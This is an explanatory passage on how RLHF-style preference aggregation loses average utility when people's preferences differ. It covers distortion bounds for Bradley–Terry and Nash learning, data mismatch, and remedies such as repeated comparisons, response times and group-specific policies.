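In the model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person chooses A over B with probability σ(t × (u(A) − u(B))). The number t is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. If t is 5, a person who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99.3% of the time.

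Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of people value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2, and every other response's is 0.08. But with t = 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons and every other pair splits evenly, so the comparisons don't reveal that A is better. With many responses, a developer would almost certainly pick one of the others and get only 40% of the achievable utility.

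If each person answers one question, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(t/2) × (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t)),

which is 2.5 for t = 5 and 5.0 for t = 10. If the language model can move freely from its original behavior, Bradley–Terry's worst-case distortion is at most the square of this number, or 6.4 for t = 5. For large t it is at least about t, roughly twice the unavoidable minimum.

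Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It trains a policy whose responses no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also concludes that no rule based on anonymous comparisons does better in the worst case, apart from lower-order terms. But a good worst-case guarantee doesn't make every choice right. In the 70/30 example, a policy trained with Nash learning without a penalty would always write the new response, because that response wins 52% of comparisons.

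Bradley–Terry's guarantee gets much worse when training has to keep the model close to its original behavior. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which distortion grows exponentially with t. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the original model almost never writes C and training can't make it common, so the real choice is between A and B. With t = 5, for example, 97.5% of people might value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 2.5% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. A's average utility is then about eight times B's. But B beats C in 3.1% of comparisons and A beats C in 3.0%, so Bradley–Terry gives B the higher score. With t = 10 and a suitably smaller minority, A's average can be more than 600 times B's.

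The construction depends on a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the model writes, as Gölz and colleagues point out. They leave open what happens without the mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, takes up that question by analyzing Bradley–Terry training with limits on the size of the rewards. The reply is more a continuation than a rebuttal, since Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

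They find that exponential growth comes from the mismatch, not the method itself. In a representative case, distortion is proportional to t × B, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the original model writes it, so even a thousandfold mismatch gives a B of only about 7. With no mismatch, the distortion is within a constant factor of the minimum.

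This is a good reason for developers to collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, and to be careful about reusing comparisons of another model's responses. But it doesn't show that Bradley–Terry comes close to maximizing average utility. The minimum is 2.5 for t = 5, and a constant factor could make the loss larger, although *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says in its lay summary that without a mismatch the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one.

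### Recording how much people care

The most direct remedy is to ask the same person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats a developer needs to rank options by average utility. In one of their methods, a person who chooses A in W out of d comparisons has an estimated utility gap of

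H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

Unlike the log odds, this estimate stays finite when someone always chooses the same response, and its average error shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the 70/30 group, the average estimate is +0.03 with one answer per person and +0.02 with four. It first turns slightly negative with five answers and reaches −0.13 with ten, still far from the true value of −0.5.

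The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this. Another of their methods randomizes the number of repeats so that most people answer only a few times. Current data collection falls well short of even five answers per person. A 2024 dataset from the chatbot leaderboard LM Arena had fewer than three votes per user in total. People who remember their earlier answers, a problem with any repeated question, would also seem to care more than they do.

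With fewer answers, a developer can make a rougher correction. Shirali and colleagues pair each answer with another from the same person to estimate how much utility gaps vary across people. If the average gap is m and the variance is v, the expected preference share is approximately

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) v,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In the 70/30 group, m is −0.5 and v is 5.25. Without the second term, the predicted share for the new response is 38%. With it, the prediction is 53%, close to the actual 52%. So once the developer knows the variance, a narrow majority is compatible with a negative average. An exact solution is harder. If every type of user labels every pair, Shirali and colleagues can train a policy directly toward the average, but only by discarding all the pairs on which the types disagree. They prove that no such direct method can use the rest consistently, so the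 developer would have to train separate reward models.

A "no preference" option doesn't measure how strong a preference is, since someone who loses 4 and someone who loses 100 would both still choose the standard response. Response times may measure this with less effort than repeated questions. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard psychological model in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. In the 70/30 group, people who lose 4 would decide about twice as fast as those who gain 1. They prove that choices and response times together can recover the average utility gap, even if each person answers only once and anonymously.

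The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person looks like someone with weak preferences. Response times also include reading time, which is longer for long responses however much the rater likes them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Their real data come from choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, not from comparisons of AI responses. Recording response times takes almost no extra work, so developers could easily test the method on their own raters.

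Developers could also ask people how much they care, but people who know that their answers affect the result have a reason to exaggerate. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has raters divide probability among the possible answers to show how much they like each one, then charges them a cost designed to make honest reporting their best strategy. This works in the paper's model, where each rater trades off that cost against how far the group's result is from their own view. Paid annotators may care little about the result, in which case carelessness is a bigger worry than exaggeration.

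### Different responses for different people

A developer who can tell users apart may not need one compromise policy for everyone. In the 70/30 example, giving the new response only to the people who prefer it raises average utility by 0.7, while the best single policy gives everyone the standard response and leaves average utility unchanged.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap and that the developer can observe, for example from users' settings. The method trains one policy that responds differently depending on a user's groups and achieves the minimum worst-case distortion within each group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. The method needs only one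 comparison from each person in the training data.

They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated choice per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. For the group that fared worst, distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. They could measure the loss directly because they had ratings and not only comparisons.

The approach depends on groups that predict what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership gives no information about preferences, the worst-case guarantee can't improve on the one for a single policy. Some questions should also get the same answer for everyone. Shirali and colleagues mention truth and safety, where a developer may reasonably decide that a widely accepted standard matters more than individual preference.
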